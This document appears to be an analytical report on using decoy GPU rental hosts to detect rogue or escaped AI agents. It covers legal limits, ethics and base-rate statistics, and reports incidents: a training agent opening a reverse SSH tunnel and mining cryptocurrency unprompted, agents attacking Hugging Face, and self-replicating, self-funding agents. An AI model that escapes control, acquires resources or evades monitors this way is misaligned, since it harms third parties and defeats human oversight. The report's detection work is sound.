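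But the violations at Alibaba kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with system measurements and training records, and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The team then found from the model's logs that the agent itself had started the actions responsible. In the most striking instance, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the cloud to an outside computer, which can then send commands back through it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop such a tunnel.

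| What the team needed to know | What answered it |
|---|---|
| Was something on the training servers breaking the network rules? | The firewall alerts |
| Was it an intruder or the agent? | The alerts matched with training records and the model's logs |
| Had anybody asked the agent to do it? | The task prompts |
| Why did the agent do it? | Nothing conclusive |

The paper calls the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects" of training, meaning that the agent used them to achieve something else. That is a reasonable guess about the tunnel, since outside access could help with many tasks. It is harder to see how mining would help an agent finish a coding task, and the paper's account of the incident doesn't explain what reward the agent could have gained from it. The logs are strong evidence that the agent did these things unprompted, but weak evidence of any particular motive. The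 account also omits the number of incidents and the amount mined.

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also had to combine records from several places. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs and from logs on an outside sandbox that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a base. SC Media's contributors found two public repositories where the agents had stored working files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 items. The retrieved items covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Three investigators working for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' reasoning.

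The sandbox's owner was in roughly the position of a GPU host, with somebody else's agents running on its machine. The logs on that machine were valuable because they covered actions that Hugging Face couldn't see from its own systems. But the developer still held the record of the agents' instructions and their reasoning about them.

### What applies to a rental host

Scanning an open server costs almost nothing, which is why the decoys above recorded many requests but few agents. Hardly anyone will pay to rent a GPU just to identify it, so a decoy rental host should get far fewer visitors but record much more information about each.

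The Sysdig case supports offering a working machine. Zenity and Symantec stopped the agents they caught, so they learned about plans but not results. The tool's developer kept returning to the Ollama server, and Clark could follow the work over three days. A rented GPU would also pass the arithmetic tests and sheep riddles that expose imitation servers. But a working machine can do real harm. If the Strix user had rented a GPU, the operator would have had to decide whether to let an attack on the auction site continue to get a better record.

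Many of the people who sent their agents to decoys took no precautions, and tenants who rent the cheapest machine may be just as careless. But the decoys recorded only people who were willing to send their prompts to an unknown server, so we can learn little from them about how a rogue AI would behave if it had thought about who might be watching.

With a tool like AgentSight, a host whose machine runs both the model and the agent could repeat most of the ROME investigation, though it might not have the original task. If a team like ROME's rented a decoy to train an agent, the operator might see an AI open a tunnel and start mining without being instructed to. The AI would look out of control, even though its developers were still running the training and could stop it at any time.

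A rental host could easily copy Palisade's planted instructions, for example into the login message, but they would work less well as a test there. An AI agent has no legitimate reason to break into a fake server, but many customers let a coding agent set up their rented machines, and that agent might respond to the message too. The host would learn that an AI had read the message, but would also have interfered with a paying customer's work.

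None of these cases tested the methods for tracing a model to its parent on weights that a stranger had brought to the machine. Visitors to the fake model servers brought prompts and tools and expected to find a model already there, so the servers' operators had no unknown model to identify. The ROME team already knew which model it was training.

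## How strong is the evidence that a tenant is a rogue AI?

A GPU rental proves little by itself, unlike a login to a fake server. The operator of a decoy host has to show both that something is wrong and that an AI is behind it.

*Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a mild form of this problem, in which a developer on a shared computer may find a planted credential and use it for real work. The problem is worse on a rental marketplace because every customer is meant to find the decoy host.

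The operator could recover some of a classic honeypot's certainty by storing fake credentials on the host, outside the tenant's container, where only a tenant that had broken out would see them. But this would also catch human hackers, and it would miss a rogue AI that stayed inside its container and paid its bills.

### Agents that lawfully rent their own computers

Evidence that an AI placed the order does not show that the tenant is a rogue AI, because several companies now advertise GPU rental by AI agents. On its homepage, *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure*, Vast.ai invites customers to start with $5 and promises "No humans required". It also publishes plug-ins that let coding agents such as Claude Code find, rent and shut down machines. Hyperbolic, another GPU marketplace, describes an agent that lists available GPUs, picks the most cost-effective, pays in stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied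 to an ordinary currency) and logs in, all without a human. Coinbase's toolkit for AI agents includes a ready-made command for renting a Hyperbolic machine, and *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026) announces a similar service.

Some agents set up other agents. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* reports an announcement by the developer Roland Bewick that in February 2026 his agent rented a server with Bitcoin, bought credits for a language model and started a second agent on the server. Bewick also said that the new agent began doing marketing for Alby, a Bitcoin wallet company.

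Other projects build agents that are meant to pay their own running costs. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an agent template called the Automaton monitors its wallet, cuts spending when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can rent servers from an associated marketplace, Conway Cloud, without an account or identity check. Its creator, Sigil, says it replicates itself and needs no human operator. Bankless notes that nobody has verified whether the marketplace works at any meaningful scale. It also reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, objects that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI.

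The best-documented case is Spore.fun, an experiment that a team at the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create children with slightly altered settings. An agent that missed this target by its deadline, for example 14 days, was meant to destroy itself. The four generations after the original agent had 2, 6, 4 and 1 members. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

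A host that could see everything Spore.fun's agents did would have seen AIs that earned money, paid their own rent and reproduced. However, the developers kept a switch that could shut down any agent, so the agents weren't outside human control. The agents also ran inside trusted execution environments, which would have kept an ordinary host from reading their instructions.

Some lawful agents come closer to the definition of a rogue AI. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. Agents at the lowest level depend on a sponsor's money. Those at the second cover their own costs, but stop if their host shuts them down. Those at the third can copy themselves to new machines faster than others remove them, and those at the fourth can also change their own code and strategies. A developer could legally launch such an agent and then lose the ability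 to direct it, which would make it a rogue AI without any theft or escape. Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could yet support themselves for long.

A tenant that pays for itself and multiplies may not contain an AI. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes servers that share freely licensed videos and follow a few fixed rules. Every 12 hours, each server checks its Bitcoin balance and decides whether to extend its lease, rent a server for a copy of itself, or send its remaining money to a richer server before expiring. In a test on replicas of the payment network and server market, €10,000 produced 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, 40 to 80 servers kept running over 510 days.

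The number of lawful agents a decoy should expect is hard to estimate. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 20,922 registered identities that publish services for agents, but its sample contained only 445 active wallets. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments made on one blockchain through x402, a payment system designed for agents. About 85% of those payments stayed within groups of linked wallets, so the total is a poor measure of how many independent customers there are.

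### The base-rate problem

Suppose, for illustration, that one tenant in 10,000 is a rogue AI, and that the operator has a test that flags 98.9% of rogue tenants and 3.06% of all others. No test for rogue AI exists, so these rates are from a good test for something easier, the NVML classifier that detects training.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 0.989 | 0.011 | 1 |
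| Everyone else | 306 | 9,693 | 9,999 |

The test will almost certainly flag the rogue tenant, but it will also flag about 306 others. The chance that a flagged tenant is a rogue AI is 0.989 / 306.96, or about 0.3%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly 300 times lower than it is now, to raise that chance to 50%.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network intruders. Erbacher (2022) revisits it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complains that it is still unclear how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

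The operator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier gives a probability, so a cloud provider can raise the threshold to flag fewer honest customers without retraining it. A higher threshold would also miss more of the tenants the operator is looking for. The example already makes the test look better than it is by assuming one verdict per tenant. The published error rates are for 30-second windows, and a tenant that stays for a week produces 20,160 of them. An operator that raised an alarm over any flagged window could suspect nearly every tenant.

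Further evidence can make it likely that a tenant is rogue if that evidence is much more common among rogue tenants than among others. A positive test result multiplies the odds that the tenant is rogue by about 32 (98.9 / 3.06), from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 310. Suppose the operator also finds files in which the tenant's agent plans how to avoid being shut down, and that such files are 1,000 times as common among rogue tenants as among others. If this evidence is independent of the test result, the odds rise to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of about 76%.

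That result depends heavily on two numbers nobody knows. If only one tenant in a million is a rogue AI, the same evidence gives a probability of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one honest tenant in 1,000 has such files, the operator would have to examine about 3,000 honest tenants and find no such files. The share of rogue tenants that have them is a guess, because nobody has a confirmed rogue tenant to examine.

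### When the signs share a cause

The 76% also assumes that honest tenants with the worrying files are no more likely than other honest tenants to fail the first test. If one in 1,000 honest tenants has such files, ten of the 9,999 do. Under that assumption, the test would flag only 3% of those ten, or 0.3 tenants on average. But suppose all ten are research groups studying agents that improve themselves. They would all have files about shutdown and be training models, so the test might flag every one. The operator would then have ten innocent suspects for each rogue AI, and the probability that a suspect is a rogue AI would fall from 76% to 9%.

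Ling and colleagues had this problem when they tried to separate real purchases by agents from payments staged to make a service look popular. In older markets, investigators look for signs of staging such as regular intervals between payments, identical amounts, and many wallets funded from a single source. Honest AI agents produce all three patterns because they run automatically and pay fixed prices, and the company that manages their wallets often fills them from one account.

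A decoy's operator could easily overestimate the evidence by treating related signs as independent. Suppose a tenant never logs in by hand, works through the night, pays in cryptocurrency and tops up its account in small, equal amounts. An operator who thought each sign made a rogue AI ten times more likely might multiply them to get 10,000, which would raise a one-in-10,000 suspicion to 50%. But the tenant could be somebody's harmless automated agent, which would explain all four signs. If the signs always occur together, all four make a rogue AI only ten times more likely, and the probability is 0.1%.

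Ling and colleagues solved this by checking whether the money ever reached anyone outside the linked wallets, which automation couldn't explain. A decoy's operator similarly needs evidence about who directs the agent and who could stop it, rather than more evidence that it is an agent.

### Which evidence separates what

| Evidence, strongest first | What it separates well | What it leaves open |
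|---|---|---|
| A match to stolen weights | Unauthorised copies from ordinary customers' models | Whether a thief or the model itself is in charge |
| The agent's instructions, notes and logs | Work a person ordered from work the agent gave itself | Orders given elsewhere; missing or false records |
| Payment and account history | Tenants with an identifiable person behind them from those without | Who controls an anonymous wallet |
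| No human log-ins | People working by hand from automated tenants | Whether anybody is supervising the automation |
| Telemetry | Training from inference, and busy periods from idle ones | What the work is for and who controls it |

This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured these signs on real rogue tenants. A match to stolen weights ranks first because almost no innocent tenant could produce one, but it is also the evidence an operator is least likely to get. A rogue AI could run on public weights, as Palisade's Qwen copies did, and its weights would then match a model that thousands of ordinary customers use.

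The agent's records are the best evidence of whether a person gave the orders, but their tone can mislead the operator. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents ran continuously and tried to earn money. After the researchers lengthened the time between its active periods, one agent rewrote its self-description around a message that began "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." On a decoy, that file would look like the work of an AI trying to survive, but in this case researchers controlled when the agent ran.

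Less dramatic files may be more useful, such as one that contains the address of a code repository. Each of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers checks a repository every sixty seconds and installs any changes. The servers pay their own rent, but whoever controls the repository can reprogram them all, so an operator who found its address would have somebody to contact.

Payment records can also lead to a person, though the platform usually has them and the host doesn't. The blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment, and Ling and colleagues warn that a shared source of money doesn't prove that wallets have the same owner. Outgoing payments may be more informative. Qu and colleagues expect that the first self-funding agents will probably share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, because people build them for profit. Regular payments to an outside wallet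 would therefore suggest a human beneficiary, who may not control the agent.

The absence of human log-ins is weak evidence that a tenant is a rogue AI on a marketplace designed for customers to rent through software. A manual log-in does little to rule one out, since an AI can type commands into a terminal or pay a person to do so.

### Thief or rogue AI?

If a laboratory confirms that the weights on the decoy are its own unreleased model, that nearly rules out an ordinary customer, but the tenant could still be either a human thief or an escaped AI, since both would have the same weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that human thieves were running nine stolen copies for every copy that had escaped by itself. A match would then leave the chance of a rogue AI at 10%, however exact the match was. The same reasoning applies to any other ratio.

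The laboratory should first check that the tenant isn't one of its own staff, a business partner or a safety tester. After that, most of the evidence has to come from outside the rented machine.

| Explanation | What would confirm it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | A contract or project that covers this rental | The laboratory |
| Theft by a person | Traces of an intruder or employee copying the weights; a person who opened the account or gives the agent its orders | The laboratory, the platform, payment companies, police |
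| Escape by the AI | Logs in which the model starts the transfer without instructions to do so; no person directing it since | The laboratory for the transfer, the platform for the account and payments |

ROME's developers had logs of their agent's tool use, so they could show that it had opened a tunnel unprompted. A laboratory investigating a suspected escape would need equally good records of what its model was doing when the weights left. If it had kept no records, or if the model had deleted them, the laboratory might be unable to tell an escape from a theft.

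Confirming a rogue AI is harder than confirming a theft because investigators can find a thief, but they can't rule out every person who might be sending the AI instructions. The platform could test for such a person by asking the account holder to pause the agent for ten minutes. If it pauses, somebody seems to be in charge. But an AI with access to the account's email could answer the message and pause itself, so the platform would also have to verify that a real person was replying, perhaps through an identity check of the kind the law may already require.

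Both explanations can also be true. A thief might steal a model, set it up as an agent and later lose control of it, or an escaped AI might hire people who think they are working for a human client. Evidence about how the weights left the laboratory wouldn't show who controls them months later.

The operator can contact the laboratory without first determining whether the model escaped or was stolen, because the laboratory needs to know in either case that an unreleased model is running where it shouldn't be. The distinction matters more for public statements. Announcing the first escaped AI would be a serious mistake if the evidence also fits an ordinary theft.

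### What an untouched decoy shows

Suppose that 1% of the offers on a marketplace are decoys and a rogue AI rents 50 machines at random. Each machine has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the AI misses every decoy with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and rents at least one with a probability of about 40%. Other behaviour gives very different results:

| What the rogue AI does | Chance of renting at least one decoy |
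|---|---|
| Rents one machine and stays there | 1% |
| Rents 50, but recognises and avoids half the decoys | 22% |
| Rents 50 at random | 40% |
| Rents 300 at random | 95% |
| Rents only confidential machines, when no decoy is confidential | 0% |

Decoys are much better at catching an AI that keeps spreading to new machines than one that stays on the same few. Running even 1% of a marketplace's GPUs as decoys would be ambitious. Vast.ai advertises more than 20,000 GPUs, so 1% would be about 200, although the decoys would earn rent like any other machine.

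If no decoy detects a rogue AI, the operator learns little about whether a single one is renting machines. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that one rogue AI is renting 50 machines at random, and that any decoy it rented would detect it. The lack of detections should lower that estimate only to about 6%. It would be strong evidence against ten such AIs, because the chance that all ten would miss every decoy is less than 1%. It would be no evidence against an AI that breaks into servers instead of renting them.

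A small decoy can't establish that rogue tenants are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 tenants is a rogue AI, an operator would need to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen tenants and find none, and be able to recognise a rogue AI if one were there. A machine with 100 tenants a year would take 300 years to reach that number. A large platform might reach it fairly quickly, but would need the right to examine its tenants.

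*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes watching for changes from a baseline instead. In the example with 10,000 tenants, the baseline would be about 306 false alarms. That number would vary by about 17 through chance, so the operator couldn't detect one extra rogue AI from the total. A jump to 400 would be too large to be chance, but it might only mean that a new kind of lawful agent had become popular.

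If the decoys have detected no rogue AIs, the operator could make that record more informative by testing them. It could give harmless agents a budget and a job that needs a GPU, without telling them which machines are decoys. It could then count how often the agents rent a decoy and how often the staff reading the logs recognise them. If the staff miss most of the test agents, they would probably miss a rogue AI too. If they recognise most of them, the result would be less conclusive, because the test agents would have no reason to hide.

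## Is it lawful and right to inspect a tenant?

Owning a machine doesn't give an operator a general right to read what a tenant does on it. Whether the operator may look depends on the country, the contract, and how the operator copies the data. No known court ruling deals with a decoy GPU host, so a judge would have to apply rules that legislators wrote mainly for telephone calls, email and break-ins.

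### Interception under US law

The main federal obstacle is the Wiretap Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), it is a crime to use a machine to capture other people's communications without court approval, unless one of the parties agreed beforehand. Using or disclosing the results of an illegal wiretap is also a crime, so an operator couldn't make an unlawful recording acceptable by giving it to an AI laboratory. The same chapter of the U.S. Code authorises civil damages.

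The legality of inspection depends heavily on when the operator copies the text. Federal appeals courts have mostly held that an interception must happen while the message is in transit. Using a tool like AgentSight, which copies prompts as they pass through the encryption library, is close to a clear case of interception. Opening a transcript that the agent saved an hour ago probably isn't interception, though other laws may forbid it.

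Text that passes between a model and an agent on the same machine is harder to classify. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California dismissed a wiretapping charge over a device that recorded keystrokes between a keyboard and a computer. The court reasoned that the signal didn't travel over a system affecting interstate commerce. A host could argue the same about traffic that never leaves its machine, but a single trial court's ruling offers little protection.

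Communications companies have their own exception under Section 2511 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023), which lets a provider's staff intercept messages in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. The Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, confirms that the exception covers electronic services as well as telephone companies.

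A host that gives its tenant an internet connection can fairly claim to be such a provider. But it would still have to show why it needed to read the prompts, since renting out a GPU doesn't require it. The exception fits best when a tenant tries to break out of its container, because the host is then protecting its own machine. A tenant that stays in its container and attacks somebody else's website does little harm to the host's property, and the exception doesn't mention protecting the public.

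The U.S. Code also bars companies that carry voice calls for the public from monitoring them at random, except for quality checks. The ban doesn't cover data services, but an operator that sampled tenants' prompts at random for research would still have trouble justifying the sampling as necessary.

Consent is a firmer basis. Under federal law, the tenant's prior agreement is enough, provided the operator isn't intercepting messages to commit a crime or another wrong. Some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. The agreement also has to cover what the operator does. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit over Gmail scanning proceed, partly because Google's general terms hadn't told users that it would read their email to build advertising profiles. A clause about "maintaining security" would therefore cover scanning for malware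 much better than archiving prompts for AI research.

### Why a paying tenant differs from an intruder

Visitors to Symantec's and Zenity's decoys sent their prompts to the decoys, so the operator of such a decoy can argue that it was a party to the conversation and agreed to the recording. A rental host can't easily make that argument, because it only supplies the machine on which the tenant's agent runs, and the agent is writing to the tenant's own model or to a company such as OpenAI.

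Another exception lets investigators acting under legal authority intercept a "computer trespasser's" messages with the computer owner's permission. It can help a honeypot that works with the police, but not a private operator acting alone. USLegal's *Computer Trespasser Law and Legal Definition* gives the statute's definition of a trespasser as a person who accesses a protected computer without authorisation and so has no reasonable expectation of privacy. The definition excludes anyone the owner or operator knows to have an existing contract for access to "all or part" of the computer.

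A paying tenant has that kind of contract. Read literally, the words "or part" would exclude even a tenant that broke out of its container, because it had a contract for part of the machine. The police could still get a warrant, but they might not be able to use the exception for intruders.

A tenant that rented under a false name is a harder case. The law professor Orin Kerr, in *Cybercrime's Scope*, points out that most computer-crime statutes don't define "access", and finds the meaning of "without authorisation" even more ambiguous. A court could decide that a tenant who lied on the sign-up form had no authorisation, or that the tenant was authorised and only broke the terms.

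Congress didn't consider AI tenants that act for no person or company. The Wiretap Act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and government staff, so such an AI might not count as a trespasser and probably couldn't sue the operator. But the ban on interception doesn't require a communication to have a human author, and a human may be at the other end of the conversation.

It is also unclear whether an AI can be a party to the rental contract. US law on electronic contracts treats the acts of an automated agent as those of the person it acts for. When Bewick's agent rented a server with Bitcoin, Bewick could be the customer. A rogue AI acts for no such person, so there might be no valid contract. In that case, there might also be no consent to monitoring, and no contract would exclude the tenant from the definition of a trespasser.

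An operator can't justify an inspection programme with that argument, because it would have to inspect a tenant to find out whether a person was there, and nearly everyone it inspected would be a real customer.

### Telemetry, stored files and trade secrets

The Wiretap Act doesn't restrict readings of power or temperature, which aren't communications. Network addresses and connection times fall under a separate federal law on pen registers, devices that record who contacts whom. Recording them normally requires a court order, but providers may do so to operate, maintain and test their service or to protect it and its users from abuse. A host should find it easier to justify recording this data than reading prompts.

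The Stored Communications Act is the main federal law covering files on the disk. It generally lets a service provider look at what it stores but limits what the provider may disclose. A service open to the public usually may not disclose the contents of customers' communications without consent, but it may do so to protect its own rights or property, or to warn the authorities of an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. It may also give police evidence of a crime that it found inadvertently, though a decoy's operator would struggle to argue that it found the evidence that way.

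The act is less strict about account records, which a provider may give to a private party such as an AI laboratory. Model weights are hard to classify because Congress wrote the act with email and similar messages in mind. A court might well decide that a tenant's prompts are communications and its weights are not.

Copying weights may break trade-secret law instead. Information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company's private fine-tuned model could qualify. If a host copies the model after promising confidentiality, the copying can be unlawful even if the host never sells or uses it. The host might argue that the owner failed to take reasonable steps by putting the weights in a stranger's container, but that argument is weaker if the platform forbids hosts from looking inside.

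### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, which a tenant's prompts, logs or training data may well contain. The tenant is usually the "controller", who decides why to use the data, and the rental company is a "processor" acting for the tenant. Under Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement*, the company may process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions and must require equal protection from any subprocessor it appoints. The agreement's definition of a subprocessor looks wide enough to include an ordinary host.

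An operator that reads the data for its own research becomes a controller and needs its own legal ground. The most plausible is "legitimate interests", which requires the operator to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people whose data it reads. Network security counts as such an interest under the regulation if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The operator would normally also have to tell those people about the processing, unless that would seriously undermine its purpose.

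Keeping a tenant's model can raise the same problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. A saved copy of the weights could therefore itself be personal data.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires member states to prohibit people from tapping or storing messages on public networks without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. The rule covers traffic data too, such as who contacted whom and when. Analysing packet sizes and timing could therefore need more justification in Europe than in the United States, even if the operator never reads the messages. Each country has its own version of the rule, so the requirements for a host may differ between Germany and Ireland.

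### What hosts have promised

A host's contract may forbid inspection even where the law would allow it. TensorDock, a marketplace much like Vast.ai, calls its hosts suppliers, and its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) forbids them to access customers' data or the machines customers are using "without prior written consent from TensorDock". Hosts also agree not to disclose customers' data and to cover the losses if they do. If a host seriously or persistently breaks the agreement, TensorDock may close the host's account and seize its earnings.

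TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024) applies to both hosts and customers. It prohibits intercepting or monitoring a system's data or traffic without permission, and collecting personal information by deceit. It also prohibits security research on or through the service without written permission, and running a decoy host would very likely count as security research.

TensorDock reserves the right to intercept traffic, investigate violations and report them to the police, but a host can't rely on that right. TensorDock's *Terms of Service* govern customers and refer hosts to the supplier agreement, which grants no such right.

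Vast.ai also requires hosts to isolate and protect clients' data under its data protection policy, and forbids them to use rented hardware for any other purpose. Secretly observing tenants would at least be hard to reconcile with both rules.

Some companies do tell customers that someone may examine their activity. SF Compute's *Supplier Provided* terms let the supplier investigate suspected violations "about which we have actual knowledge", report them, and block or intercept traffic from customers who break the rules. The supplier may also use "usage data", such as system logs and metrics, to maintain and improve the service. The terms treat this data as separate from the customer's content. GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* also lets the company report suspected illegal activity to the police and hand over the relevant data.

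These clauses are useful models, but they are meant for dealing with abuse and don't obviously permit an operator to attract customers in order to study them.

### The argument for giving providers a public role

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest policy case for watching tenants. It argues that companies supplying large amounts of computing power should help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help to detect money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. These providers already have the machines and billing records, and they can cut customers off. Without their help, regulators would depend on what AI developers choose to report.

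| Role | What the provider would do | What Heim and colleagues consider feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much computing power | Highly feasible, since providers already keep many of these records |
| Verifier | Check identities and whether the work matches what the customer declared | Likely feasible for identity, training or inference, and amount of computation; not for details of the model or data |
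| Enforcer | Restrict or stop customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account; not for a particular model |

The gaps in the right-hand column matter most for rogue AI. Heim and colleagues say a provider might have to disable an AI that behaves like a computer worm, but that providers can't currently act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that respects confidentiality can therefore close an account, but may have no way to learn that it belongs to a rogue AI.

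Their proposal also concerns much larger customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues think this limits the harm to privacy, because such customers are companies and the GDPR mainly protects individuals. Many tenants of a decoy on a cheap marketplace would be individuals, so this argument doesn't apply there.

The safeguards carry over better. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring only for riskier work. Providers would report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and customers would have a way to appeal. Heim and colleagues also worry that governments could misuse the access. They note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts. An operator that archives tenants' prompts should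 expect that somebody may demand the archive.

### Checking who the customer is

Checking a tenant's identity could reduce the need to inspect its workload. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US providers verify large customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify anyone who opens an account.

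Egan and Heim write in a footnote that a rogue AI might seek out computing power to copy itself, so providers should check that whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity. But their scheme applies only above a threshold set for training the most powerful models, and it excludes computing power for running finished ones. It would therefore not cover an AI that needed two GPUs to run.

Lowering the threshold far enough to include that AI would also include students and hobbyists renting a single card. That may be acceptable, since showing identification is less intrusive than having a stranger read one's prompts. An identity check wouldn't stop a rogue AI that paid a person to open the account or used a stolen identity, but it would give investigators a name to start from.

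The US government began building such a system under Executive Order 14110, which Heim and colleagues' paper uses as its case study, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later duties come from export controls. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), companies can get a licence to sell certain chips to China only if the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

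A wider rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier can be liable if it was aware of a high probability that such a company would get access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks and treats a failure to provide enough information as a red flag.

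The threshold equals about 750 NVIDIA H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A decoy with eight H100s would have about 1% of that. The rule also concerns where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, and a rogue AI may have no company at all. But the rule does get large data centres into the habit of asking who their customers are, which a later rule could build on.

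Even this rule may not survive a challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't an export. The department also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed.

### The moral case for and against looking

An operator might reasonably think that the law gives too little weight to the harm that inspection could prevent. If an AI has escaped and is copying itself, finding it a week earlier could prevent serious harm, and the operator may be the only person who can read its instructions. The developer might not know that the model has escaped, or might prefer not to disclose it.

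This argument justifies searching one suspicious tenant much better than it justifies searching everyone. If one tenant in 10,000 is a rogue AI, an operator that reads everything has to search 9,999 innocent customers to find it. Some of them will have medical records or private messages on the machine that belong to other people, who never chose to rent anything. Investigators can also look for an escaped AI without reading customers' files, for example through better logs at the laboratories and identity checks at the platforms.

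Deception makes inspection harder to justify, and some decoys deceive tenants more than others. A host that doesn't say why it rents out its GPU still delivers the machine the customer paid for, but a host that promises not to look and then looks has broken its word. On Vast.ai, *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* tells customers they can run private models "with confidence". Someone running a decoy there would profit from a sense of privacy they knew to be partly false. Forging attestation reports would be even worse, because it would defeat a protection that careful customers had specifically sought.

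Secret inspection could also damage the rental market. If customers learn that some cheap hosts read their prompts for research but can't tell which ones, honest hosts lose business too. Companies can move to a large cloud or pay for confidential computing, but students and small developers may have no other option. Once decoys are an accepted practice, a host caught stealing data can also claim it was doing research.

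The best reply is that hosts could read everything all along. Vast.ai warns that security varies among providers, and a customer who learns about decoys gets a more accurate idea of the risk. This is a good reason to tell customers what hosts can see, but it does little to justify exploiting those who don't know.

### Applying the Menlo Report

Network researchers have faced similar problems, for example when they record traffic from hijacked computers without the owners' knowledge. The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to guide such work. It took three principles from the Belmont Report, the standard American guide to research on human subjects, and added a fourth about law and the public interest.

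Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part in a study, and considering those whose data is involved without their knowledge. Researchers can't fully explain a decoy to each tenant without defeating its purpose. Ethics boards sometimes waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impossible. Measuring a GPU's power draw might qualify, but reading a company's prompts and copying its model would not, because the risk would be more than minimal.

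Beneficence requires researchers to compare likely benefits with likely harms and to reduce the harms. A decoy is sure to intrude on innocent tenants, but its benefits are very uncertain because no decoy is known to have caught a rogue AI. That favours collecting less data, at least until the operator has a specific reason to collect more.

Justice concerns who bears the burden of inspection. A decoy with low prices and few identity checks would mostly observe people who have little money, lack bank cards or value privacy. If detecting rogue AI benefits everyone, those customers shouldn't bear the whole burden. A platform that sampled machines at every price would spread the burden more fairly and be less likely to miss an AI with money.

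Respect for law and public interest includes obeying contracts as well as statutes, being open about methods, and accepting responsibility for the results. An operator can publish its rules and totals without revealing which machines are decoys, as Ozyrus suggested for honeypots in general.

The Menlo Report isn't binding on private hosts. A university would normally send a project like this to an ethics board, but a hobbyist with a gaming PC has no board to ask. That is one reason to leave decoys to organisations that have one.

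### When the workload is dangerous

An operator that discovers an attack, like the attempt on the French auction site, has to think about the victims as well as the tenant. Leaving the agent running might reveal its methods or its other machines, but the site's owner hasn't agreed to be harmed for that knowledge. Once the operator knows about the attack, it should expect to answer for letting it continue, even if merely watching wouldn't make it an accomplice.

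The operator should usually block the harmful traffic first, and can do this without destroying evidence. Pausing a container or virtual machine stops its programs but leaves their memory in place, whereas switching the machine off erases it. The operator shouldn't follow the agent onto other computers, even if it finds the passwords for them, because that could itself be a break-in.

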